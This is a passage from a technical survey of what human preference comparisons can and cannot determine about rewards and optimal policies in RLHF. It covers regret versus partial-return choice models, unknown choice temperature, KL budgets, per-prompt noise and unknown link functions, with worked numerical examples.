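Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now and stop, or take nothing now and 3 at the next step. Waiting is worth 3γ, so it is better if γ is above one third. Comparisons of single steps reveal how the rewards 0, 1 and 3 differ, but their win rates don't depend on γ, so they can't show whether the agent should wait. Comparisons of two-step segments would show this. With τ = 1, waiting would win 85 percent of the time if γ were 0.9 and 40 percent if γ were 0.2.

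Comparisons based on partial return can determine the reward of every possible transition. Skalse and colleagues prove this for logistic comparisons when the temperature and discount factor are known and the data include comparisons between segments of any length. This doesn't contradict Knox and colleagues' counterexamples, which remove one or more of these conditions.

### What regret comparisons determine

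For the regret model, Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the set of optimal policies even if the developer doesn't know the discount factor. The theorem assumes that:

- the data contain every pair of segments of some fixed length, infinitely often;
- the segment with less regret wins more than half the time, and segments with equal regret win equally often;
- the learner uses the same choice model and can fit any reward function and discount factor.

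The proof uses only the order of the segments, so it works with or without noise and doesn't require a logistic link function. Segments containing only optimal actions have zero regret, so they rank highest. Together they contain every optimal action in every state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only those actions.

In the task that can end early, continuing at the first step has a regret of 1 under the original rewards, so finishing wins 73 percent of the time. When 2 is added to the reward at each step, finishing has a regret of 4 and wins only 2 percent of the time. The constant can now be inferred from the labels, because annotators take into account what the agent could have earned later.

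The theorem's weakness is that annotators can judge by regret only if they can recognise optimal behaviour, so they must already know much of what the developer wants to learn from them. Assuming this may be reasonable for a simple delivery route, but much less so for a chess position the annotator doesn't understand.

### The experiment with human annotators

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people who guided a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these rules by playing, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of mostly three-step segments. The researchers collected data from 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk but excluded 58 after a comprehension test and another 35 who had preferred hitting a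 sheep to avoiding one, which left 50 people and 1,812 labels.

The regret model predicted the labels better, with an average log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the observed choice a probability of about 56, 54 and 50 percent, so neither model predicts individual choices well. With the full dataset, the rewards learned under both models led to near-optimal policies. With only 18 to 90 labels, the regret model's rewards did so more often.

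The constant per step mattered much more. Without the pairs in which a segment ended early, the partial-return policy scored −12.7 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. The regret policy still scored 0.999.

The exclusions probably favour regret somewhat, since the remaining participants understand the task well. The experiment also can't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes, because nothing in the delivery task is random. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, distinguish regret from a model based on the change in expected return, which gives credit for lucky outcomes. The two models make the same predictions unless chance plays a role.

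### Whether people judge by regret

In the delivery data, people seem to follow neither model exactly. Knox and colleagues fitted a more flexible model with separate weights for partial return, the value of the final state and the value of the starting state. Relative to a weight of 1 for partial return, the final state had a weight of 0.94 and the starting state 0.53. The regret model would give all three the same weight, and the partial return model would give the two states none. In simulations, fitting the regret model to labels based on partial return did worse than fitting the partial return model to labels based on regret.

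*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the reverse mistake can be fairly harmless. If people judge by regret but the developer assumes partial return, the fitted "reward" approximates the optimal advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which is regret with its sign reversed. If the fit is exact, the best action in every state has a reward of zero, so maximising this reward gives the same optimal policies whatever the discount factor. But if errors make the fitted rewards around some loop add up to more than zero, the agent may do best by going round it forever. Knox and colleagues recommend skipping the second optimisation and choosing the action with the highest fitted value in each state.

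How people judge also depends on what they are shown and taught. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, participants who saw each segment's regret or partial return closely followed the measure they saw, as did participants trained to use one of the two. Showing people the measure requires knowing the reward in advance, so that result only shows what is possible. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect that depended on the setting. When a follow-up experiment asked people to apply their training in a new task, those trained to use one of the measures didn't follow it, possibly because the training tired them out. A developer can therefore make a choice model more accurate, but can't assume that it will be accurate.

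Other researchers weaken the assumptions further. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return model takes into account the states where a segment starts and ends without assuming that annotators value them by optimal play. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward and defines the optimal policy directly from pairwise preferences.

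### Changes to the reward that leave the optimal policy unchanged

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to a reward leave the optimal policies unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) builds on those results in a broader theory of inferring rewards from behaviour.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state that equals zero once the task has ended. The added terms cancel over a whole episode, except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy, so the optimal policy doesn't change. S′-redistribution also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

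The full set of harmless changes is larger. Two rewards, R₁ and R₂, have the same optimal policies exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[ R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Suboptimal actions can become better or worse by any amount, as long as they stay suboptimal.

A policy with a KL penalty is more sensitive, because it depends on how much worse the other actions are. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a corresponding result for an entropy penalty, which rewards randomness and is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. For a given policy and any choice of state values, exactly one reward function of state and action produces that policy with those values. The policy therefore determines the reward only up to potential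 shaping, averaged over the next state.

This also explains when adding a constant to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1, adding c at every step is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. If the task can end, Φ must be zero after it ends, so adding c is no longer potential shaping and can change the optimal policy.

The optimal advantage is the expected reward after potential shaping with Φ = V*. If choices are logistic and the developer knows τ and γ, regret comparisons determine these advantages and therefore the KL-regularised policy. But S′-redistribution leaves regret comparisons unchanged, which matters if the environment changes. Suppose the gamble pays 1 or 0 instead of 11 or −10. It is still worth 0.5 on average, so regret comparisons are the same for both versions. If the chance of winning later fell to 10 percent,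 the new version would be worth 0.1 and the original −7.9.

### When a response counts as a single action

A language model also takes a sequence of actions, because it writes one token at a time. One can still treat a complete response as a single action if annotators compare complete responses to the same prompt, the reward depends only on the prompt and the response, and nothing after the response matters.

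When a whole response counts as one action, adding a constant to every response's reward doesn't change the optimal policy, and a discount factor has no effect because there are no later rewards. The reward-based and regret-based choice models also agree, because the regret of a response is V*(x) − r(x,y), and V*(x) cancels when annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. A bonus for each token would affect the preference data, since complete responses vary in length. Noiseless labels would identify the best response, but not the KL-regularised policy.

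In a conversation, a reply affects what the user writes next, so a clarifying question may have little value in itself but improve every later answer. Knox and colleagues point out that developers of systems such as ChatGPT learned rewards from conversations with several turns, but then trained the model as if each reply were the last, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero. If annotators judged only the immediate merit of a reply, this trains the model to ignore how its replies affect later turns. If they judged by regret, the learned score already accounts for the rest of the conversation, and choosing the best-scoring reply at each turn is optimal. The same labels are compatible with both interpretations, so the developer also needs to know whether annotators judged immediate merit or regret.

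## An unknown choice temperature

Developers rarely know the temperature τ that they need to turn win rates into a policy. Most set it to 1, and they can't use the comparisons to check that value, because every positive τ fits the win rates equally well.

### Two explanations for the same choices

If one multiplies every reward and the temperature in the Bradley-Terry formula by the same number k, then

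(k r(y) − k r(y')) / (kτ) = (r(y) − r(y')) / τ,

so no win rate changes. The hypotheses (r, τ) and (kr, kτ) are therefore observationally equivalent for every k above zero. Labelling more pairs doesn't help, since the same factor cancels in each of them.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, face the same ambiguity when they infer the payoffs of a game from how two opponents play it. A careful player in a game with small payoffs behaves exactly like an erratic player in a game with large ones. A 73 percent win rate could likewise come from a small difference that annotators judge with little noise or a large difference that they judge with a lot of noise. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every reward gap, so a pair that annotators label correctly 90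 percent of the time becomes one they label correctly 75 percent of the time.

In the running example, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, two such hypotheses look like this:

| Rewards of A, B, C | τ | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |

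The policies differ because β, the penalty per unit of divergence from the reference policy, is measured in units of reward. In the second row, the improvement from C to A is worth twice as much reward but β is the same, so the optimal policy moves further from the reference policy.

Theorems that recover a reward from behaviour usually assume that the temperature is known. Cao and colleagues derive a formula for the reward that includes the logarithm of the policy multiplied by the temperature, which is the coefficient of the entropy term, and they assume that the observer knows this coefficient. They point out that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, tacitly sets it to 1. Recent work on preference learning does much the same. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a temperature of 1, which implies that the best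 response beats the worst at most 73 percent of the time, so a single pair with a 90 percent win rate would contradict these assumptions.

### What the win rates still determine

Let u(y) = r(y)/τ be the standardised reward. If a chain of comparisons links the responses, the win rates determine u up to a constant. Substituting r = τu into the closed form for the optimal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(λ u(y)), with λ = τ/β.

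The only unknown on the right is λ. The data therefore confine the optimum to a one-parameter family of policies, which starts at the reference policy (λ = 0) and approaches the policy that always gives the best response as λ grows. For u = (2, 1, 0) and a uniform reference policy, some members are:

| λ | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Average of u | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |
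| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.32 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.98 | 1.01 |

Dividing all rewards by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the ranking and the best response are the same under every hypothesis. Training should also make the best response more likely and the worst less likely under every hypothesis. This is because the derivative of log π(y) with respect to λ is u(y) minus the policy's average of u, which is always positive for the best response and always negative for the worst.

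Even unlimited comparisons may not determine whether the optimal policy raises or lowers the probability of a response ranked between the best and the worst. Suppose u = (2, 1.5, 0). The reference policy gives B a probability of 0.33, while the optimal probability is 0.35 at λ = 1 and 0.27 at λ = 2.

As λ rises, the average of u rises at a rate equal to the variance of u under the current policy, and the divergence rises at λ times that rate. Each policy in the family has the highest average reward of any policy with the same divergence or less. So the comparisons determine the whole trade-off curve between reward and divergence, but not which point on it to choose.

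### A wrong temperature acts as a different price

Suppose the true temperature is τ but the developer assumes τ̂. The fitted rewards come out as τ̂u, which is the true reward multiplied by τ̂/τ. The resulting policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(τ̂ r(y) / (τβ)),

and this is the optimal policy for the true reward at a KL coefficient of βτ/τ̂. A developer who assumes a temperature of 1 when it is really 2 gets the policy that would be right if divergence cost twice as much.

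How much this loses depends on the direction of the error. Take the first hypothesis, with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and τ = β = 1. The optimal objective is 1.31 and the reference policy's is 1.00. Assuming τ̂ = 0.5 lowers the objective to 1.24, assuming 2 lowers it to 1.19, and assuming 4 lowers it to 0.98, which is worse than not training at all. An underestimate can't do that. Along the family, the objective changes with λ at a rate of

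β (τ/β − λ) × (variance of u),

so it climbs steadily from the reference policy to the optimum and falls after that. Underestimating τ means stopping early on the climb. Overestimating it means going past the top, possibly a long way past.

These losses are real if β is a stated exchange rate between reward and divergence. For example, a developer might measure reward in minutes of users' time saved and accept one unit of divergence in exchange for five minutes. The right policy then depends on how many minutes separate A from C, and the win rates don't determine that number.

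More often, developers adjust β. Halpern and colleagues, for example, treat the corresponding quantity in their objective as a control parameter for drift. A developer who assumes τ̂ = 1 and tries every β gets the same set of policies as one who knows the true temperature. The policy that the second developer finds at β = 1 appears at some other value in the first developer's search. Since both choose a policy by its results, they can end up with the same model, and assuming the wrong temperature does no harm.

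If the fitted reward is exact, a policy's win rate against the reference policy always rises with λ, so choosing β by win rate alone always favours the smallest β on the list. The developer therefore also has to measure whatever the penalty was meant to protect, such as fluency or variety, and choose β by weighing that against the win rate, a judgement that replaces the unknown temperature.

Copying β from another project is riskier. Suppose a second group of annotators wants the same things as the first but is twice as noisy. The standardised rewards halve, so the same β produces the policy that 2β produced with the first group, and the model stays closer to the reference policy.

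### A budget instead of a price

The temperature also drops out if the developer fixes a limit on divergence. The problem is then to

maximise E_x E_{y∼π} r(x,y) subject to E_x KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ κ,

where κ is the KL budget. Multiplying the reward by k multiplies every policy's average reward by k, which doesn't change which policy has the highest. The constraint doesn't mention the reward at all. So (r, τ) and (kr, kτ) have the same solution.

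In the running example, a divergence budget of 0.27 selects the policy (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) under both hypotheses, and a budget of 0.66 selects (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) under both. Each budget determines one member of the family because the divergence rises with λ. The penalty coefficient that would have led to the same policy differs between the hypotheses (for a budget of 0.27, it is 1 under the first and 2 under the second), but the developer doesn't need to know it.

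Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, works with a budget for this reason. For the KL divergence and a class of similar measures, Kallus shows that the budgeted policy doesn't change if a constant is added to the rewards for each prompt or all rewards are multiplied by one positive number. Under further conditions, the choice curve can also be unknown. The argument assumes that the budget binds, meaning that a policy that always gave the best response would exceed it. In the example, this requires a budget below log 3 ≈ 1.10. With a larger budget, the optimal policy always answers A, whatever the temperature.

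The ratio of noise to reward also limits what training on a finite dataset can achieve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a lower bound for training under a KL limit with a limited number of Bradley-Terry labels. The bound depends on the noise relative to the variation in the true rewards.

A developer who sets a divergence budget can no longer let the amount of divergence depend on how much reward is at stake. Suppose the rewards are 0.02, 0.01 and 0, with a temperature of 0.01. The win rates are again 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, and a budget of 0.27 again gives (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). With a divergence penalty of β = 1, the optimal policy would be about (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), because the differences in reward are too small to justify more divergence. The budget is an improvement if the developer can judge how much divergence is safe better than how much reward should justify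 a given divergence.

### A temperature for each prompt

So far, every prompt has had the same temperature. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives each prompt its own noise scale, on the grounds that some prompts, such as those with an unclear task, are harder to judge. Multiplying a single prompt's rewards and temperature by the same positive number then leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The data therefore leave one unknown factor per prompt, and a budget for the average divergence removes only one factor in total.

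Suppose users send two prompts equally often, one asking for a limerick and the other for a safe drug dose. Each prompt has three responses with win rates of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, so u = (2, 1, 0) for both. The average budget is 0.27 and the reference policy is uniform. The stakes may be the same for both prompts. Alternatively, a good answer about the dose may matter more but be harder for annotators to recognise, so that a larger reward gap and a higher temperature cancel.

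| τ for limerick and dose | Limerick policy | Dose policy | Divergence spent on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.27 and 0.27 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.56, 0.29, 0.15 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.13 and 0.40 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.28 | 0.81, 0.16, 0.03 | 0.01 and 0.52 |

In the second row, the shared budget gives both prompts the same multiplier β, so λ is 1/β for the limerick and 2/β for the dose. Setting the average divergence to 0.27 gives β ≈ 1.52, which makes λ about 0.66 for the limerick and 1.32 for the dose. All three rows fit the same win rates and meet the same budget, so the developer can't choose among them without knowing how the stakes of the two prompts compare.

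The loss of reward in this example is moderate. If the second row is true, the best average reward within the budget is 2.40, compared with 1.50 for the reference policy. Treating the prompts alike yields 2.36. Getting the stakes backwards, and so using most of the budget on limericks, yields 2.26.

Kallus's result doesn't cover this case, because it applies the same choice curve to every prompt. A separate budget for each prompt would make the policy unique again, since each prompt has its own family and its own stopping point. With a budget of 0.27 for each prompt, the policy is the one in the first row, whatever the temperatures are. But this ignores the stakes, so the model changes its limericks as much as its medical advice. The unknown temperatures don't affect the ranking within each prompt or the best response to it, because no positive factor can change them.

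### Ways to fix the scale

A developer can remove the ambiguity by declaring how large the rewards are. Virk and colleagues do this for games. They write the payoffs as a weighted combination of known features and require the vector of weights to have length 1. Observed play then determines both the weights and the temperature, provided that the features are varied enough and that the players don't choose all their actions equally often. (Play that looks uniformly random could come from any temperature if all the payoffs are equal.)

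The assumed length alone sets the scale. If the true length is 5 and the analyst assumes 1, the estimated temperature is a fifth of the true one, so a temperature of 2 is estimated as 0.4. The relative weights are still right. Virk and colleagues reasonably consider this often good enough for modelling behaviour, but an alignment developer with a fixed β would apply a penalty five times too high.

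Normalising each prompt separately requires a stronger assumption. If the developer scales the rewards so that the best and worst responses to every prompt differ by 1, then u = (2, 1, 0) and u = (4, 2, 0) both become (1, 0.5, 0). This assumes that every prompt matters equally, which was unknown for the limerick and the drug dose. It also discards the difference between prompts on which people nearly agree and prompts on which they are nearly indifferent.

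When the reward is a weighted sum of several known scores, requiring the weights to sum to one can determine τ. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use this to personalise a model. They start with a library of models, each trained for a single score, and infer from a person's choices how much weight to give each score. The choices determine the ratio of each weight to τ, provided the comparisons vary the scores in enough different ways to separate their effects. Suppose these ratios are 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity. If the weights sum to one, τ must be 1/4 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Shen and colleagues rescale the score differences so that the weighted sum never exceeds 1 in size. They explain that they don't set τ to 1 because that would then confine all win rates to between 27 and 73 percent.

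The answer depends on the units of the scores. If someone records brevity on a scale with twice as many points, the ratios become 3 and 0.5, the temperature becomes 0.29 and the weight on accuracy rises to 0.86. The person's choices are the same, but the implied reward for a given gain in accuracy is 14 percent larger, and at a fixed β the optimal policy would move further from the reference policy. Shen and colleagues standardise each score by its spread in a separate sample, which makes the units less arbitrary but makes them depend on that sample. The scale hardly matters for their purpose, because they merge the models in proportion to the weights and never penalise divergence.

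Both of these methods define a unit of reward. To learn about the stakes themselves, the developer needs a measurement from outside the choices. Imagine asking annotators whether A is better than B by at least c units, where c is a known amount. In the model that Khorasani and colleagues use, the perceived difference exceeds c with probability

σ( (r(A) − r(B) − c) / τ ).

The log-odds of this answer are lower than those of the ordinary comparison by c/τ, so comparing the two gives τ. With c = 1, 50 percent of annotators would say yes under the hypothesis with rewards 2, 1, 0, and 62 percent would under the one with rewards 4, 2, 0. Both hypotheses predict the same results for every ordinary comparison.

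Some datasets record how strongly annotators prefer the winner, for example on a scale from 1 to 3. This would serve as an outside measure if "much better" meant a fixed amount of reward. It might instead mean that the difference is large compared with the annotator's own uncertainty. The probability of answering "much better" is then σ((r(A) − r(B))/τ − c), which is 50 percent under both hypotheses, so asking the question adds no information. Khorasani and colleagues examined the strength labels in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. When the other annotators of a pair agreed on the winner, a further annotator sided with them 96 percent of the time if their preferences were weak and 100 percent of the time if they were strong. The labels therefore carry information, but as Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge, the pattern could reflect either a larger reward gap or a gap that is larger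 relative to noise.

Khorasani and colleagues prove that known thresholds determine a prompt's scale only if one can't reproduce them all by giving each response a fixed bonus or handicap. A single comparison never meets this condition, because the reward gap between its two responses is unknown and a change in that gap can offset the threshold. Two different thresholds for the same pair do meet it. So does a threshold of 1 on each of A–B, B–C and A–C, because bonuses that produce the first two thresholds would produce a threshold of 2 on A–C. Almost no existing data meet the condition, because most prompts have just one pair of responses. It holds for 12 of 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data and none of 6,765 in its predecessor, HelpSteer2.

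Khorasani and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict each prompt's scale from features of the prompt, keeping the average scale at 1. On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, with a reward model as judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the learned scales beat one trained with ordinary DPO 65 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the same method with a constant scale. This is evidence that adjusting the training loss by prompt is useful, but not that the network found the true temperatures, which Khorasani and colleagues don't claim. They prove that, without a correction for length, a prompt can receive a larger scale just because its responses vary more in length.

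A developer with a budget needs to know only the relative stakes of different prompts, and comparisons across prompts could in principle supply them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes asking annotators to compare responses to two different prompts, because such pairs tend to differ more in quality, which makes the labels more accurate. If all cross-prompt comparisons share one temperature, their log-odds also put the reward gaps of both prompts on a common scale. But it is a lot to assume that the temperature is shared and that people can say whether a good limerick is better than a mediocre answer about a drug dose. People might find it easier to say which of the two prompts they would rather have answered well.

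### Finding the best response takes fewer labels

A developer who only wants the best response can ignore the temperature and needs less data than one who wants the full policy. Suppose there are two responses with a true win rate of 0.73, a uniform reference policy and τ = β = 1. If the developer collects n labels and picks the response that won more often, the probability of picking the wrong one is at most e^(−0.12n), so about six more labels halve this bound. The full policy requires an estimate of the win rate itself, and the expected shortfall in the objective is about 1/(2n), so halving it takes twice as many labels.

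The same contrast holds in the much larger problems that Kang studies. Besides learning from a fixed dataset, Kang considers a learner that gathers new comparisons from its current policy. The total loss from its top-ranked response stays below a constant however long it runs, while the existing bound for the full policy grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The difference comes from the assumed margin between the best response and the rest. With this margin, the loss from the top-ranked response in each round is either zero or at least some minimum amount, and the probability of a nonzero loss falls exponentially. Kang fixes the temperature at 1, which is harmless here because r and r/τ have the same top response.

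In Kang's simulations, with six possible responses per prompt, the loss from the top-ranked response was close to zero well before the hundredth round. With a fixed dataset of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than a 1/n curve (R² of 0.88 against 0.66 on a log scale). Three things weaken this support. Kang searched for a problem in which the best response leads by at least 0.2 on every prompt, and the 47th candidate was the first to qualify. The learner could also fit a reward that ties all the responses, which the theorem rules out. The simulations measured only the loss from the top-ranked response, so they don't show the full policy lagging behind in the same runs.

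The temperature still affects how many labels it takes to identify the best response. If it doubles while the rewards stay the same, the win rate in the two-response example falls from 0.73 to 0.62, and halving the bound takes about 22 additional labels instead of six. The temperature also mattered in the gridworld experiment in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which used simulated annotators. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.1 made no difference to the learned behaviour, but doubling it made the results worse.

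## An unknown choice curve

A developer who doesn't know the temperature can still assume that the choice curve is logistic, but there is little reason to think human judgement follows that curve exactly. Suppose the developer knows only that the curve is increasing and is the same for every prompt. If training limits the KL divergence from the reference policy instead of penalizing it, unlimited comparisons can still determine the optimal policy, but only when prompts have at least three possible responses and the reward gaps between them vary enough.

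### From reward gaps to a single index

Let F be the unknown link function, so that y beats y' with probability F(r(x,y) − r(x,y')). Under a budget κ, the optimal policy has the usual closed form, with β set to the one value at which the divergence equals κ. Solving for the reward, as in DPO, gives

r(x,y) − r(x,y') = β t*(x,y,y'),

where t* = log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − log( π*(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x) ).

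The win rate is therefore F(βt*). If we define a new curve G(u) = F(βu), the win rate is G(t*). F was already unknown, so working with G adds no unknowns, and β no longer appears separately. DPO starts from the same substitution but assumes the curve is logistic with a known slope.

This reduction is due to Kallus. Economists call the result a single-index model because the prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through one number, the index t*. If the policy class contains π*, then some policy in the class has this index, and the developer can search for the policy and the curve together.

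When the choice curve is unknown, the data determine the index only up to an increasing transformation. Suppose a candidate policy has an index t, and the true index is t* = m(t) for some increasing function m. The true win rates are G(m(t)). Applying m and then G gives another increasing curve, so the candidate fits the data perfectly. The budgeted policy does not change if all rewards are rescaled by a common factor or shifted by a constant for each prompt, but in general it does change if large reward gaps grow by a different factor from small ones. Identifying the policy therefore requires ruling out every m except a straight line through zero.

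### Two responses per prompt

With only two possible responses per prompt, this can't be done. Suppose two prompts are equally common, the reference policy is uniform, and the divergence budget is 0.22. The better response wins 73 percent of the time on the first prompt and 88 percent on the second.

| Reward gaps on the two prompts | Link function for a gap u ≥ 0 | Win rates | Optimal probability of the better response |
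|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | σ(u) | 0.73 and 0.88 | 0.73 and 0.88 |
| 1 and 4 | σ(√u) | 0.73 and 0.88 | 0.64 and 0.91 |

Both link functions are increasing and, when mirrored for negative gaps, treat the two responses symmetrically. The second hypothesis makes the second prompt more important, so the optimal policy uses more of the budget there. Any other pair of gaps would also fit the data, as long as the second is larger. The data imply only that the first probability lies between 0.50 and 0.82 and the second between 0.82 and 0.93. Adding more prompts with two responses each wouldn't show which hypothesis is right, because their win rates would only rank the prompts by gap size.

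*On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, 2026) shows that the right ranking is still sufficient for policy improvement, and that a class of training losses yields a reward with that ranking even when some labels are wrong. In the closed form, a fitted reward that ranks the responses to each prompt correctly gives the better ones larger multipliers, so the average true reward can't fall below that of the reference policy.

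In the example, the loss from choosing the wrong hypothesis is small. If the true gaps are 1 and 2 and the worse responses have a reward of zero, the reference policy has an average reward of 0.75, compared with 1.23 for the policy in the second row and 1.25 for the optimal policy.

### What a third response adds

In the running example, A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time. Equal win rates imply equal reward gaps whatever the curve's shape, so the three rewards are evenly spaced. With a budget of 0.27, the developer can therefore find the optimal policy, (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), without knowing that the curve is logistic.

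The triple also gives two points on the curve. If g is the gap between A and B, then F(g) = 0.73 and F(2g) = 0.88. Since every prompt has the same curve, these points also settle the two-prompt example. A pair with a win rate of 0.88 must have twice the gap of a pair with a win rate of 0.73, which rules out gaps of 1 and 4.

Suppose instead that A beat C only 80 percent of the time. No reward could explain this under the Bradley-Terry model, but with an unknown curve it just means that F(2g) = 0.80. Such a curve can fit many results that the logistic curve can't, but it still constrains the data. A must beat C more often than it beats B. And if another prompt has three responses where the first beats the second 73 percent of the time and the second beats the third equally often, the first must beat the third 80 percent of the time. If it doesn't, the curve may differ between prompts, or the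 choices may not come from a single reward.

### Why the transformation must be linear

The same reasoning works for gaps of unequal size. For any policy, the index for A over C is the sum of the index for A over B and the index for B over C. This holds for the true policy and for a candidate that fits the data. If the candidate's two smaller gaps are u and v, then

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Setting v = u gives m(2u) = 2m(u), and repeating the step gives m(ku) = k m(u) for any whole number k. The same holds for fractions, since k steps of size u/k add up to u. So m is linear on the rational multiples of u, and because m never decreases, it must be linear between them too. Hence m(u) = au for some constant a, and the candidate leads to the same budgeted policy as the truth. With only two responses, there is no second gap to add to the first, so one learns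 at most that m treats positive and negative gaps symmetrically.

Kallus's theorem has a richness condition to guarantee that the equation holds for enough values of u and v. For each candidate policy, let M be the largest gap it implies between two responses. There must be some δ > 0 such that, whenever u and u + v lie between −M and M and |v| < δ, the data cover a prompt with three responses whose implied gaps are u, v and u + v. Comparisons must also cover every pair of responses that the reference policy can produce. The win rates then determine the log ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy, up to one positive factor and a constant for each prompt.

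A finite list of prompts and responses can't meet the condition literally, because it has only finitely many gaps. The theorem describes a limit in which prompts vary continuously. That may be a fair idealisation of natural language, but it is hard to check, since the condition applies to every policy in the class. Many real datasets also contain only one pair of responses for each prompt, so annotators never compare all three pairs among three responses. The fitted network has to infer the missing comparisons from similar prompts. If it generalises poorly, the three-response argument rests on unreliable estimates.

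Knowing the distribution of reward gaps up to scale, for example that it is a bell curve of unknown width, would also rule out curved transformations. The developer could then infer the gaps, up to that scale, by ranking the pairs by win rate, because the pair at the 90th percentile of win rates must also be at the 90th percentile of gaps. Two responses per prompt would be enough. But this assumption about the distribution replaces the one about the link function, and it isn't obviously easier to defend.

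### When the responses leave gaps in the chain

A developer who doesn't know the curve learns much less from a few responses when no win rates match. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1.5 and 0, and the true curve is logistic with τ = 1. Then A beats B 62 percent of the time, B beats C 82 percent of the time, and A beats C 88 percent of the time. From these win rates, the developer learns only that B's reward is closer to A's than to C's. It could be almost at the midpoint or almost equal to A's. With a budget of 0.27, B's optimal probability could be anything from 0.24 to 0.48 (the true value is 0.34).

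One well-placed response can close the gap. Let D have a reward of 1:

- A beats B and B beats D 62 percent of the time each, so these gaps are equal. Call them g.
- The gap between A and D is therefore 2g, and A beats D 73 percent of the time.
- D also beats C 73 percent of the time, so the gap between D and C is 2g as well.

The gap between A and C is therefore 4g, and B is three quarters of the way from C to A, which determines the budgeted policy. In practice win rates rarely match exactly, and each new response would narrow the range for B without reducing it to a point. The responses can belong to different prompts, because the curve is the same for every prompt and a match between pairs on different prompts is just as informative.

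### A curve that differs between pairs

All of this depends on equal win rates meaning equal gaps, which fails if some responses are harder to judge than others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which the perceived quality of each response follows a normal distribution with its own mean r and spread s. If the errors are independent, y beats y' with probability

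Φ( (r(y) − r(y')) / √(s(y)² + s(y')²) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Now take the win rates 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88 from the running example. They fit evenly spaced rewards if A and C have the same spread and B's is slightly smaller. They also fit a gap of 0.75 between A and B and 0.47 between B and C, with spreads of 1, 0.71 and 0.26. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the budgeted policy is not.

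*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses this problem by also collecting absolute judgements, which record whether a response exceeds a fixed level of quality. Judgements at two different levels are enough to determine a response's mean and spread. If 84 percent of judgements place a response above level 0 and 50 percent place it above level 2, its mean and spread must both be 2. In a simulation, a model trained with judgements at two levels recovered the means and variances, while baselines trained only on preferences did not. The method works only if annotators apply the same standard to every response, which is hard when the prompts range from limericks to medical questions.

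Without anchors or a specific noise distribution, preference data determine very little about the reward. If the only assumption is that the better response wins more than half the time, with a choice curve that may differ from pair to pair, the data cannot distinguish the true reward from any other that ranks each pair the same way. Economists have recovered rewards up to scale under this assumption when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but Kallus doubts that this can extend to anything much more flexible.

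### Three ways to fit the policy

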